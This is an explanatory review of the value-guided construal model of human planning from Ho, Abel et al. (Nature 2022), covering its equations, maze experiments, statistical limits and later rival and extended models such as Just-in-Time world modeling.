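# "People construct simplified mental representations to plan" (Ho, Abel et al., Nature 2022): the model, the experiments and what followed

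## How does the model say people should simplify a problem before planning?

Value-guided construal is a theory of how people with little time, memory and attention still manage to plan in complicated surroundings. Ho, Abel and colleagues proposed it in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (*Nature*, 2022). According to the theory, people first settle on a simplified picture of the task, called a construal, and then plan within it rather than over everything they can see. A good construal leaves out as much as possible while still leading to a plan that works. The six authors, psychologists and computer scientists at Princeton and Brown universities, expressed the theory as a mathematical model and tested it on people finding their way through mazes on a screen.

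Ho, Abel and colleagues depart from a view that goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in the 1960s and 1970s described planning in two stages. A person represents the problem, then searches that representation for a good plan. In chess, the representation includes the board, the pieces and the rules, and the player searches by imagining moves and replies until a promising line turns up. Nobody can imagine all of them, so a player might look only a few moves ahead or follow up only the moves that seem promising. This is called heuristic search, which means planning by simulating promising action sequences first, over a fixed representation of the task. Most later research in psychology and artificial intelligence was about the search, including how far ahead people look, which lines they drop and how they group actions into larger chunks. Researchers generally assumed that the representation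 itself was complete and unchanging.

Ho and colleagues point out that a chess player can think about a few pieces in one part of the board and forget the rest. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) explain why this might save so much effort. The possible courses of action multiply with every choice the planner faces, so a well-chosen simplification at the outset can shrink the whole search. The *Nature* paper compares simplified representations to maps. A satellite photograph of Princeton shows every tree and roof, while a cycling map and a road map of the town each leave out nearly all of that detail. The two maps leave out different things because cyclists and drivers have different purposes.

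### Tasks, plans and the price of thinking

The model starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal description of a task in which one decision leads on to another. An MDP has a set of states (in a maze, the squares one could stand on), a starting state s0, and a set of actions (the four arrow keys). It also has a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a utility function U(s), which scores each state. A plan, or policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The value of a plan from a given state is the utility of that state plus the expected value of wherever the plan leads next:

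V(s) = U(s) + Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all actions a and all next states s′. An ordinary planning algorithm takes the task as given and looks for the plan with the highest value. A plan here has no memory, so it prescribes the same thing every time the walker stands on the same square.

The other ingredient is resource rationality, the view that minds make the best use of limited time, memory and attention. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, present it as a correction to the classical view that people maximise expected utility and reason by the laws of logic and probability. Decades of experiments had found systematic departures from that view. A resource-rational analysis keeps the idea of an optimum but defines it as the best way of thinking that a limited mind could carry out. In planning, the best construal is therefore the one with the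 highest value after subtracting the mental effort it requires.

### What goes into a construal

Ho and colleagues divide a task into cause-effect relationships. In their example of a living room, walking towards the couch makes you hit it, and pulling on the coffee table makes it move. These relationships can interact, since someone pulling the table may back into the couch. The researchers consider such interactions a key source of complexity in a task, so in their model a construal keeps or drops relationships.

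Formally, each relationship is a function φ(s′ | s, a) that gives every possible transition a number between 0 and 1. A construal c is a subset of these functions. To get the simplified world that goes with it, one multiplies the functions in the subset together and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ the product of φ(s′ | s, a) over every φ in c

Machine-learning researchers call this construction a product of experts. Any single factor can rule out an outcome by assigning it zero. In the maze model, the factor for ordinary movement gives probability 0.99999 to moving in the direction of the key pressed and 0.00001 to staying put. An obstacle's factor gives 0 to entering its square and 1 to everything else. If the key points toward the obstacle, multiplying the two factors gives 0 for entering and 0.00001 for staying put. After rescaling, the walker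 stays put with certainty, so the key correctly has no effect. Without the small chance of staying put, every product would be zero and there would be nothing to rescale. If the construal leaves out the obstacle's factor, the walker in the simplified world can walk through the obstacle.

A construal keeps the states, actions and utilities of the real task and changes only what the planner expects to happen. Ignoring an obstacle therefore leaves the grid the same size, unlike a state abstraction that merges squares. In the mazes, every construal also includes the rule for movement and the central walls, which are the same on every trial, so the only choice is which obstacles to include.

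### Scoring a construal

A plan can look excellent in the simplified world and go badly in the real one. Someone whose picture of the living room contains the coffee table but not the couch will plan to pull the table straight back, and will then trip. Ho and colleagues therefore separate computing a plan from using it. They write π_c for the best plan in the simplified world, and define its behavioural utility as what that plan earns in the actual task:

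U(π_c) = U(s0) + Σ π_c(a | s0) P(s′ | s0, a) V(s′)

Here P is the real transition function, and V is the value of following π_c in the real task, regardless of how well the planner expected things to go.

From this they subtract a cognitive cost, which is simply the number of relationships in the construal, written |c|. The difference is the value of representation:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Counting relationships is one of the simplest costs the model could use. Ho and colleagues justify it as a rough measure of the length of a description of the simplified world. They note that one could add costs specific to a particular planning algorithm, but they wanted to assume as little as possible about the algorithm. Because each step in the maze has a utility of −1, the model assumes, without any measurement, that keeping one obstacle in mind lowers utility by exactly as much as walking one extra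 step.

Finding the best construal means solving one problem inside another. An outer loop goes through construals, and for each construal an inner loop computes the best plan. The model does not then assume that people always pick the winner. It has them choose by a softmax rule, under which better construals are more likely and slightly worse ones still have a chance:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / α)

The temperature α controls how much probability the rule gives to construals with lower value. Ho and colleagues set it at 0.1 for the predictions they registered before the experiments, which makes a construal worth one unit less than another about 22,000 times less likely. To predict how aware people will be of an obstacle, they add up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

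### A worked example

This example uses an invented maze, not one from the paper. The start is at the bottom left, and the goal is four squares to the right and four squares up. Fixed walls fill the middle. The shorter route, up the left side and along the top, would take 8 steps, but obstacle A blocks the top left corner. The route around the right side is open and takes 10 steps, because a kink in the wall forces a detour. It never comes within three squares of A. Obstacle B is next to this route, on its outer side, in a spot that no route of 10 steps or fewer would cross.

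Each step has a reward of −1. As in the paper, a discount factor of 0.99 per step keeps the totals finite, so the second step counts as −0.99, the third as −0.99², and so on. The 10-step route is worth −(1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.01, or about −9.56.

A planner who leaves A out expects the left-hand route to be open and shorter, so they plan to go up the left side. In the real maze, they reach A, press the key and stay put. The plan has no memory, so they keep pressing the same key forever. Each step has a reward of −1, so the discounted total is −1/0.01 = −100.

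| Obstacles in the construal | What the plan does in the real maze | Behavioural utility | Cost | VOR | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Walks the 10-step route | −9.56 | 1 | −10.56 | 99.995% |
| A and B | Walks the 10-step route | −9.56 | 2 | −11.56 | 0.005% |
| None | Gets stuck at A | −100 | 0 | −100 | Practically 0 |
| B | Gets stuck at A | −100 | 1 | −101 | Practically 0 |

So the construal almost certainly includes A, and it includes B only about once in 22,000 times. The model predicts that people will think about A, which the walker never goes near, and ignore B, which the walker brushes past. An obstacle matters if leaving it out would spoil the plan, and that can be true even when it is far from the walker's path.

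Heuristic search can also make a planner more aware of some obstacles than others, though only as a by-product. A planner who imagines walking through the full maze will notice whatever the imagined walks run into. In this maze that would include A, since the planner would try the tempting route first, and it could well include B. The accounts differ most over irrelevant obstacles near the start, which a search tends to run into, and over distant ones that close off a whole route. Ho and colleagues do not regard the two ideas as incompatible in general, because a person could use construal to choose a simplified representation of the maze and then use heuristic search to plan within it.

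*People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a plain-language post by one of the paper's authors that shares its title, reduces relevance to a question: "Which obstacles, if they were removed, would change the best route?" Removing A opens the left-hand way, while removing B changes nothing. The question is a good guide, but it does not always agree with the equations. If a second obstacle is placed just behind A, removing either one alone changes nothing because the other still blocks the way, so the question counts neither as relevant. Under the equations, a planner who ignores both gets stuck, while a planner who includes either one is safe. The two construals that include only one of these obstacles tie, and each obstacle has a probability of about one half of being included.

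Such middling probabilities are rare. *Control of mental representations in human planning* (Ho, Abel et al., 2021), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, reports that only 2 of the 84 obstacles in the first set of mazes had a predicted probability between 0.10 and 0.90. In the example, getting stuck costs about 90 units more than walking the best route and including an obstacle costs 1, but the low temperature turns even a difference of 1 into near certainty. People's reports of how aware they were of an obstacle are unlikely to be so clear-cut.

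### Changing the picture along the way

Partly for this reason, Ho and colleagues built a second version in which the planner can revise the construal at each stage of the plan. An obstacle that affects only the first few moves might well get less attention overall than one that affects decisions across half the maze, and a model with a single fixed construal can't capture that difference.

The revised version is itself an MDP. Its states are pairs, made up of a position in the maze and the construal the planner currently holds, and its actions are choices of the next construal. With seven obstacles on a grid of 11 by 11 squares, there can be as many as 15,488 such pairs. The best achievable value from position s with construal c is

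V(s, c) = U(s) + max over c′ of [ Σ P(s′ | s, c′) V(s′, c′) − |c′ − c| ]

P(s′ | s, c′) is the probability that one move of the plan for c′ takes the walker from s to s′ in the real maze. The last term counts the relationships in the new construal that were missing from the old one. Adding an obstacle increases this count by 1, while keeping or dropping one doesn't change it. The planner starts with a construal that contains no obstacles. Without the last term, the model would not penalize replacing the entire construal at every step.

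An obstacle's score is now the share of the plan during which it is in the construal, and this gives graded predictions. In the invented maze, the planner needs A at the start, because without it the left-hand way looks better. Once the planner has moved two squares along the bottom, the right-hand way is shorter even if the planner ignores A (8 steps against 10). From then on, keeping A and dropping it are equally good, so a planner who picks at random between equally good options will soon drop it. A's score ends up well below one, although the plan would have failed without it.

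Ho and colleagues first ran this version with the temperature still at 0.1. They then ran fitted versions, which add random noise to both the plans and the changes of construal. For each experimental measure, they searched 300 combinations of noise settings for the one that best matched people's answers. To keep the computation manageable, they restricted the fitted versions to construals of three obstacles. Because the noise settings were chosen to fit the data, a close match is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the data were collected.

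### A standard to measure people against

To derive the ideal predictions for the single-construal model, Ho, Abel and colleagues evaluated every possible construal. Each of the seven obstacles can be in or out independently, which makes 2⁷ = 128 construals. Twenty obstacles would make more than a million. For each construal, their program multiplied the factors together, solved exactly for the best plan, ran that plan in the real maze and subtracted the cost. One construal is always the full maze, so the procedure does all the work of planning without simplification and also plans for every other construal. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, arguing that finding the best construal takes more computation than including every object.

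Ho and colleagues had already conceded the complaint about the enumeration. They write that readers should not take the procedure for "a process model of human construal". Their model defines which construals would be best, as a standard against which to check what people attend to. This follows a distinction made by the vision scientist David Marr, which Lieder and Griffiths also rely on. A theory at Marr's computational level identifies the problem a mind has to solve and the ideal solution, while a theory at the algorithmic level describes the steps by which the mind gets there. Value-guided construal is a computational-level theory, and da Silva Castanheira and colleagues also read it as a model that leaves the mechanism open.

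Ho, Abel et al. go further and claim that people actively simplify a problem to make planning easier, and that the pattern of what people notice is more than a by-product of search. The equations for the ideal construal cannot establish this on their own, because quite different mechanisms could leave people with much the same obstacles in mind. The researchers therefore needed experiments that compared the model with its rivals.

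In TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, Ho suggested that people might find good construals without trying them all by solving the simplest one first and adding details only as needed. Background knowledge could perhaps help, as when a chess player makes sure to consider the queen. In the invented maze, the planner starts with no obstacles, plans to go up the left side, sees that A is in the way, adds A, plans again and finds the 10-step route. This takes two rounds of planning instead of the four needed to try every construal, and the planner never considers B.

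## What did the maze experiments find?

Ho and colleagues tested the model in four preregistered online planning experiments. In total, 825 people provided 84,215 observations on nine measures of which obstacles they had in mind. On every measure, people paid more attention to the obstacles in the model's construals. It is less clear how much of this comes from planning, because people also notice things by looking at a maze or moving through it. When the researchers controlled for looking and moving, most of the effect on recall accuracy remained, but less than a third of the effect on awareness ratings did.

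### The task

In the basic task, participants looked down on a maze of 11 by 11 squares and used the arrow keys to move a blue circle to a goal. Black walls in the shape of a plus sign stood in the middle of every maze. Seven blue obstacles surrounded the walls. Each was made of four squares, like a Tetris piece, and could not be pushed. The obstacles, the start and the goal changed on every trial. Participants could see the whole maze at once, so before planning a route they only had to choose which obstacles to take into account.

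A green square on the goal shrank to nothing within one second, but each key press returned it to full size. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus if they reached the goal before the square vanished, so stopping to think on the way could lose them money. They had five seconds before the first step. The bonus rewarded people for continuing to move, not for finding a short route, whereas in the model every step carries a penalty.

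### The four planning experiments

In the initial experiment, 161 people (after exclusions) each solved 12 mazes. After each maze, they saw a picture of it with its seven obstacles highlighted one at a time. For each obstacle, they answered "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" on an eight-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

Ho and colleagues sorted the 84 obstacles by whether the model gave them a probability above one half, and separately by whether participants' average awareness of them was above one half. The two sortings agreed more often than expected by chance (χ² = 23.03, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). The effect size was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, so there were many mismatches.

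A regression on the individual ratings gives a better idea of the size of the effect. When the model's prediction rose by one standard deviation, awareness rose by 0.133, or about one step on the eight-point scale. Nearly all the predictions were close to 0 or 1, so their standard deviation was at most about one half. The gap in awareness between obstacles the model includes and those it leaves out was therefore at least twice 0.133, or roughly a quarter of the scale.

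The p-values for this regression and most of the later ones are below 10⁻¹⁶, which probably overstates the certainty. The regressions allowed for differences between people and between mazes, but not for other differences between individual obstacles, so they treated the 13,342 ratings of the same 84 obstacles as more independent than they were. The χ² test is safer to rely on because it counts each obstacle only once.

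Participants in the initial experiment could see the obstacles throughout, so their awareness ratings might reflect what they saw while moving. In the up-front planning experiment (162 people), participants had up to a minute to plan before their first step, when the obstacles became invisible but still blocked the way. On half of the trials, the maze also disappeared after two steps and the awareness questions began immediately. The effect was 0.115 on the full trials and 0.106 on those that ended early. In the paper's earlier version, Ho and colleagues report no significant difference between the two in how well the model predicted awareness (p = 0.21). The pattern apparently existed before people had carried out most of their plan.

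Obstacles that matter to the plan often lie near the best route, so a person who simply remembers what was near the route might give much the same answers as a person with a good construal. To separate these explanations, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with critical obstacles, which lie far from the best route but block an entire alternative way to the goal, as obstacle A does in the worked example. If memory depends on closeness to the route, people should remember critical obstacles poorly and irrelevant obstacles near the route well. Value-guided construal predicts the opposite, so these obstacles provide the strongest test in the paper.

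The critical mazes measured 13 by 13 squares and had five obstacles each. The 156 participants solved each maze twice, and again the obstacles vanished at the first step. Half of the participants rated their awareness. The other half took a recall test, in which they saw the central walls with a green and a yellow obstacle, only one of which had been in the maze. They picked the one they thought had been there and then rated their confidence. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Accuracy on this test doesn't depend on how well people can judge their own awareness.

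A rise of one standard deviation in the model's prediction multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9, enough to raise a 75% chance of being right to about 85%. Confidence rose by 0.104 and awareness by 0.175. The team had also preregistered a direct comparison between critical and irrelevant obstacles, and the earlier version of the paper includes it. People were more accurate and more confident about critical obstacles, and more aware of them.

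All these measures come after planning has finished. In the process-tracing experiment, Ho and colleagues tried to follow planning as it happened. Each obstacle was visible only while participants held the mouse over it, and they could reveal no more obstacles after pressing the first arrow key. The researchers recorded whether people hovered over each obstacle and for how long, with 167 people on the initial mazes and 179 on the critical ones. The model predicted both measures. They are not pure measures of a construal, though, because participants had to find an obstacle before they could dismiss it as irrelevant, so some of the hovering must have been exploration.

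The table gives results for the nine measures. The effects come from the single-construal model with settings the team chose in advance, and the R² values come from the fitted version that revises its construal along the way.

| Experiment and measure | People | Effect of one standard deviation in the prediction | R² of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: awareness | 161 | +0.133 | 0.53 |
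| Up-front planning: awareness | 162 | +0.115 (full trials), +0.106 (ended early) | 0.44 |
| Critical mazes: recall accuracy | 78 | Odds × 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Critical mazes: confidence | 78 | +0.104 | 0.81 |
| Critical mazes: awareness | 78 | +0.175 | 0.74 |
| Process tracing, initial mazes: hovering | 167 | Odds × 2.0 | 0.42 |
| Process tracing, initial mazes: duration | 167 | 17% longer | 0.30 |
| Process tracing, critical mazes: hovering | 179 | Odds × 2.2 | 0.61 |
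| Process tracing, critical mazes: duration | 179 | 45% longer | 0.48 |

R² is the share of the variation in the obstacles' average scores that the model accounts for. It ranges from 0.30 for hover duration on the initial mazes to 0.87 for recall accuracy. Tuning the noise settings separately for each measure inflates these values somewhat. The highest values also come from the smallest set of obstacles. The four critical mazes contain only 20 obstacles in total, so the 0.87 is for a tuned fit to 20 averages. The fit improved further when the researchers allowed for biases in the model's plans, such as a bias toward the edge of the maze. The basic finding doesn't depend on this tuning, since the version with fixed settings also predicted people's responses.

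### Looking and moving without planning

Ho and colleagues ran two control experiments to find out how much people would remember without planning. They paired each new participant with someone from a planning experiment, an arrangement called a yoked control.

In the perception control, participants saw the same patterns, but their task was to press the spacebar when a small red dot appeared. They saw each pattern for as long as their counterpart had studied it before making a move. No dot appeared on these trials, and participants then answered the same questions in the same order, with the word "tiles" in place of "obstacles". In the execution control, participants collected "breadcrumbs" that appeared every two steps along their counterpart's path, so they made the same moves without having to work out the route. For the critical mazes, the researchers analysed data from 172 people in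 the perception control and 161 in the execution control.

The researchers averaged the control answers for each obstacle and added these averages to the regressions for the planning experiment. If looking and moving explained everything, the model's prediction would have nothing left to contribute. It still improved the fit on all three measures from the critical mazes, but its coefficients shrank by very different amounts. For recall accuracy the coefficient went from 0.648 to 0.58, a fall of about a tenth. For confidence it went from 0.104 to 0.039, and for awareness from 0.175 to 0.054, so both lost roughly two thirds. (The accuracy coefficient is on a different scale from the others, so only the proportional changes are worth comparing, and even those only roughly.)

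Most of the apparent effect on confidence and awareness therefore overlaps with what people report when they don't need to plan. This matters because two of the four experiments rely on awareness ratings alone. The effect on recall accuracy holds up much better and is probably the strongest result in the paper.

The overlap may not be entirely due to looking and moving. People who followed the breadcrumbs retraced a route that someone else had planned around the relevant obstacles, and they could have thought about why it went that way. This would make their answers more like the planners' answers, and the regression would then underestimate how much the model explains.

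### Ten rival predictors

Even if people's answers reflect planning, they could be a by-product of heuristic search rather than evidence of a construal. Ho and colleagues therefore compared their model with ten other ways of predicting which obstacles people would notice.

Two of these came from heuristic search algorithms. Both algorithms began with estimates of the distance to the goal that accounted for the central walls but not the obstacles. One simulates repeated walks from the start and updates its estimates along the way. The other builds a graph of the squares it has examined, which lets it back out of dead ends quickly. The researchers ran each algorithm 200 times per maze and counted how often it encountered each obstacle on the way to the goal.

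Another predictor used the successor representation, which describes each place by the places a person is likely to visit from there. An obstacle scored highly if it covered squares that people would expect to cross in a maze without obstacles. A further predictor used bottlenecks, the squares that link two otherwise separate regions of the maze. People might treat these squares as subgoals and so notice the obstacles near them. The other six predictors were not based on a theory of planning. Five were an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal, the central walls, the centre of the grid and the path the person took, and the sixth was when the person came closest to the obstacle. When people had not yet moved through the maze, or were questioned too early, the researchers used the distance from the best path instead.

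For each measure, the team fitted one regression with all the suitable predictors and value-guided construal, using the version of the model that revises its construal but has fixed settings. They then removed one predictor at a time and recorded the change in the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra predictors. A large rise in AIC means the remaining predictors could not make up for the missing one.

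| Measure | Rise in AIC without value-guided construal | Largest rise without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: awareness | 499 | 1,080 (distance from path taken) |
| Up-front planning: awareness, full trials | 280 | 508 (distance from path taken) |
| Up-front planning: awareness, ended early | 204 | 244 (distance from best path) |
| Critical mazes: recall accuracy | 112 | 6 (distance from path taken) |
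| Critical mazes: confidence | 179 | 9 (distance from centre) |
| Critical mazes: awareness | 484 | 72 (distance from path taken) |
| Process tracing, initial mazes: hovering | 292 | 163 (distance from best path) |
| Process tracing, initial mazes: duration | 175 | 113 (distance from bottleneck) |
| Process tracing, critical mazes: hovering | 181 | 94 (successor representation) |
| Process tracing, critical mazes: duration | 249 | 38 (distance from centre) |

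Removing value-guided construal caused the largest loss of fit on seven of the nine measures and the second largest on the other two. Those two were awareness in the initial and up-front planning experiments, where distance from the path mattered more (more than twice as much in the initial experiment). In the critical mazes, which were designed to separate relevance from closeness, value-guided construal mattered more than distance.

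In the trials that ended early, participants were questioned after only two steps, and distance from the best path still contributed slightly more than the construal did. Participants had moved too little for passing an obstacle to explain this. People seem to keep in mind what lies along their intended route, even where it doesn't affect their choice of route, and the construal model leaves this out.

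The heuristic search algorithms predicted the memory measures poorly. Removing the algorithm that simulates whole walks barely changed the fit to any of these measures, but in the process-tracing experiment it raised AIC by 95 for hovering on the initial mazes and by 10 to 13 for the other three measures. This fits the suspicion that hovering is partly exploration, since people who cannot see the obstacles have to look for them along promising routes.

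Ho and colleagues also tried the predictors alone and in pairs. Value-guided construal was one of the two best single predictors on every measure and was always part of the best pair. They conclude that the construal is necessary and sufficient to explain what people attended to. "Sufficient" seems too strong, given how much distance from the path added in the first two experiments. The comparison also covers only two search algorithms, and another might encounter different obstacles and match people's answers better.

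### Limits of the design

All nine measures of construals are indirect. Ho and colleagues assume that people are more aware of the obstacles in their construal and remember them better. But the awareness question asked about awareness "at any point", so someone who looked at an obstacle, saw that it was irrelevant and then ignored it could truthfully give a high rating. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that awareness ratings correlated with recall accuracy (0.86) and hover duration (0.65). The measures therefore probably have a common source, but the correlations don't establish that the source is a construal.

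The evidence also comes from one kind of task, with only 16 mazes in all. The obstacles were separate shapes of equal size, so the experimenters had already divided the problem into the pieces that a construal could include or leave out. People planning in a living room or a chess game would have to make that division themselves.

The experiments did not vary the effort of keeping an obstacle in mind relative to the penalty for a worse route. In the single-construal model, the penalty for getting stuck is so large that the predictions would probably change little even if the penalty for including each obstacle were several times larger. The results are therefore good evidence that people favour relevant obstacles, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that people "optimally balance" complexity and utility, because the experiments hardly test where the balance lies.

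The R² values describe averages over many people. An average awareness of 0.5 could mean that everyone was half aware of an obstacle, or that half were fully aware of it and the rest had missed it. The regressions used individual answers and allowed for differences in how highly people rated obstacles overall. But they assumed that the model's predictions were related equally strongly to everyone's ratings, so they don't show how many of the 825 participants simplified the mazes in the way the model describes.

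## Have later studies borne the model out?

Later experiments support the general idea that people plan with a simplified representation of a task, or construal, but people's construals differ from the model's ideal in systematic ways. Two groups of researchers responded by extending the model, which is called value-guided construal. One added a penalty for changing the construal, and the other added the limits of visual attention. A third group proposed a rival account in which people never choose a construal. In the one experiment designed to distinguish this account from value-guided construal, the rival account predicted people's memories far better.

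### Getting stuck in a simplification

*Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) uses the model to explain functional fixedness, the failure to see a familiar thing in a new way. In the best-known example, from the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it, but people tend to see the box only as a container for the tacks. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho points out that people who miss the solution aren't short of effort or knowledge, since they try other ideas, such as melting the candle onto the wall, and accept the right answer as soon as they hear it.

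The explanation assumes that keeping details in mind takes effort, and so does switching from one simplification to another. Ho gives the example of a building in a walker's way. It usually makes sense to treat the building as a solid block, because people don't walk through strangers' homes to get to work. Someone used to this simplification may stick with it even when there is a useful way through.

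To test the idea, the researchers ran two preregistered online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which people found their way through mazes of blocks with notches cut into them. In the early mazes the notches were no help, so people could safely think of the blocks as solid. In later mazes a notch could serve as a shortcut. People ignored the notches when they didn't need them, and kept ignoring them when a notch would have given a better route. According to *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, a model with both costs explained people's good routes, bad routes and reaction times.

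As an invented example, suppose that a notch saves three steps, that keeping notches in mind takes effort equivalent to two steps per maze, and that switching takes effort equivalent to another two. Someone who already thinks about notches gains one step by continuing to do so. Someone who has been ignoring them would lose one step by switching, so they take the long way round. The original model can't produce this difference, because its planner starts every maze afresh. The rigidity is rational only in the short run, because over three or more such mazes the net gain from using notches would exceed the effort of switching.

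Habit could explain the overlooked notches equally well, if people simply repeat what has worked before. A switching cost could also explain almost any mistake after the fact. The model accounted for reaction times as well as mistakes, which strengthens the case for it, although breaking a habit presumably takes time too.

### Attention spills over to neighbours

In value-guided construal, an obstacle's position matters only through its effect on the plan. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suspected that position also matters because visual attention, like a spotlight, takes in whatever is close to its target. They reanalysed the awareness ratings from the initial and up-front planning experiments, and ran a new laboratory experiment with 35 people. Participants had six seconds to plan each maze while looking at its centre, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The obstacles then disappeared,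 and participants moved to the goal and rated their awareness of each obstacle. They did this 96 times, with 24 mazes each shown in four orientations.

For each obstacle, the researchers ranked the others from nearest to farthest and used those obstacles' ratings to predict its rating. In the initial experiment, the coefficients were 0.26 and 0.29 for the two nearest neighbours and −0.13 for each of the two farthest. If someone rated the nearest neighbour one point higher, they tended to rate the obstacle about a quarter of a point higher. In the new experiment, the coefficient was 0.19 for the nearest neighbour and −0.29 for the farthest. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the part of the ratings that value-guided construal predicts.

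Neighbouring obstacles might get similar ratings for another reason, though. A person who plans to go left will probably notice the obstacles on the left, so neighbours will get similar ratings even if attention never spills over. A reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, similarly suggested that people may trace a route with their attention, which spreads along the path. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that participants often noticed obstacles far from the route, which tracing alone can't explain. But people may imagine several routes before they settle on one, and the controls the researchers describe don't cover the routes people considered.

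The team also predicted that people would come closer to the model's ideal when the relevant obstacles lay mostly on one side of the screen, because people can direct their attention to the left or right half of their visual field. This held in all three datasets, but the effect looks small (the coefficient was 0.01 in the new experiment), and in three of the twelve one-sided mazes participants on average favoured the wrong side. Some people concentrated on one side whatever the maze required, and their tendency to do so in one-sided mazes correlated at 0.88 across participants with their tendency in balanced ones. Averages over participants therefore hide lasting differences in how people simplify.

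To build attention into the model, the researchers first compute the ordinary prediction P for each obstacle. They then average it with the predictions for its neighbours, meaning any obstacles within three squares:

P_new(obstacle) = ½ × [ P(obstacle) + the mean of P over its neighbours ]

If an irrelevant obstacle (P = 0) has only one neighbour, which is relevant (P = 1), the spotlight version changes both values to 0.5. It therefore predicts that people will be equally aware of the two obstacles.

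This version fitted the awareness ratings better than the original model in all three data sets. Its Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure similar to AIC, was better by 85 points for the initial experiment, 203 for up-front planning and 71 for the new one. In the new experiment the whole gain came from the balanced mazes, and the original model did better by 42 points in the one-sided mazes. The comparison used the single-construal model, so some of the gain might disappear against the version with graded predictions.

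The reviewers asked why the spotlight should be three squares wide. The researchers had taken the width from the typical distance to an obstacle's second-nearest neighbour. In response, they fitted a width to each person using the one-sided mazes and tested these widths on the balanced ones, where the fit improved by more than 1,400 points. They advise caution because each person completed few trials and seven of the 35 participants showed no usable spotlight effect.

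The reviewer's more basic objection was that the spotlight model computes the ideal construal before distorting it. The reviewer found this psychologically implausible, since a mind that already had the ideal construal would have no reason to distort it. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues agreed that the point was important but left a full solution to later work. They suggest that attention may act early, as a coarse filter that limits which construals a person considers.

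The reviewers also worried about the reliance on self-reported awareness and asked whether awareness affected performance. The researchers were surprised to find that people moved through the maze faster on trials where their awareness differed more from the model's predictions. They attributed this partly to one-sided mazes, which people solved faster. Everyone had the same six seconds to plan, so the times reflect how quickly people carried out a plan, and a person who keeps a few unnecessary obstacles in mind can still take the best route. The result is therefore less damaging to the model than it sounds, but these data provide no evidence that people benefit from construing a maze in the way that is optimal under the model.

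### Adding objects just in time

Chen and colleagues, at MIT and the University of British Columbia, start by objecting that finding the best construal takes more computation than planning with every object. People might avoid that computation by learning from experience which details tend to matter, but Chen and colleagues argue that such lessons don't carry over easily to new tasks.

In their Just-in-Time (JIT) model, an object enters the mental picture only when the simulation runs into it. For a maze, the picture at first contains just the walker, the goal and the central walls. The model plans a route to the goal with a search that is partly random, then follows the route in imagination one step at a time. Before each step, it checks the next square against the maze on the screen. If an obstacle is in the way, the model encodes it (adds it to the picture) and plans a new route from the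 current square. The model may also forget objects that haven't been relevant for a while. The construal is whatever the picture contains when the simulation reaches the goal, and the researchers average over many runs to get a probability for each object.

In the invented maze from the first section, the simulated walker usually sets off up the left side because that way looks shorter. Just below the corner it finds obstacle A, adds it to its representation and turns back to take the right-hand route. Its final representation includes A but not B, as in value-guided construal. On some runs, however, the walker goes right at once and reaches the goal without ever meeting A. JIT therefore predicts that people who never consider the left-hand route will not remember A, while value-guided construal includes A whether or not they consider that route.

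The critical obstacles were the strongest test in the *Nature* paper, but JIT also predicts that people will remember them, because a planner who tries the blocked alternative route will run into them.

Chen and colleagues fitted JIT to all nine measures from the 2022 experiments, and its predictions correlated better with people's answers than those of value-guided construal (VGC) did on every measure. The table shows three of these comparisons, followed by two from their own experiments with a falling ball. The error is the typical distance between prediction and data, on a scale from 0 to 1.

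| Measure | People | Correlation: JIT | Correlation: VGC | Error: JIT | Error: VGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mazes: recall | 78 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Initial mazes: hovering | 167 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Critical mazes: hovering | 179 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Falling ball, first experiment: recall | 220 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Falling ball, second experiment: recall | 50 | 0.84 | −0.65 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

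For recall in the mazes, the difference between 0.95 and 0.93 is too small to show which model is better, because it is based on 20 obstacles and the two models' predictions correlate with each other at 0.95. JIT does fit slightly better, though, with one fewer adjustable parameter.

The gap is much wider for hovering, but in those experiments people had to uncover the maze piece by piece with the mouse, and JIT also works piece by piece. Value-guided construal describes the best choice for someone who can see the whole maze. Hiding the obstacles may therefore favour a step-by-step account, regardless of how people plan when they can see everything.

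There is also a puzzle in JIT's fitted settings. Its search has one weight for the distance already covered and one for the estimated distance to the goal, and Chen and colleagues tuned both separately for each measure. For six of the nine measures, the best value of the second weight was negative. Taken at face value, this describes a search that prefers squares farther from the goal, which is hard to believe of people planning a route. Part of JIT's advantage may come from a search flexible enough to match many patterns. (The VGC model in the comparison had tuned settings too.)

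Chen and colleagues also compared the models' efficiency on 40 randomly generated mazes. They scored each model by the length of its route, the number of squares its search examined and the number of objects in its representation, and varied the weights of the last two. JIT scored best under most settings. Value-guided construal scored best only when the number of squares had no weight and the number of objects had little. When the number of squares had a large weight and the number of objects a small one, including every object scored best.

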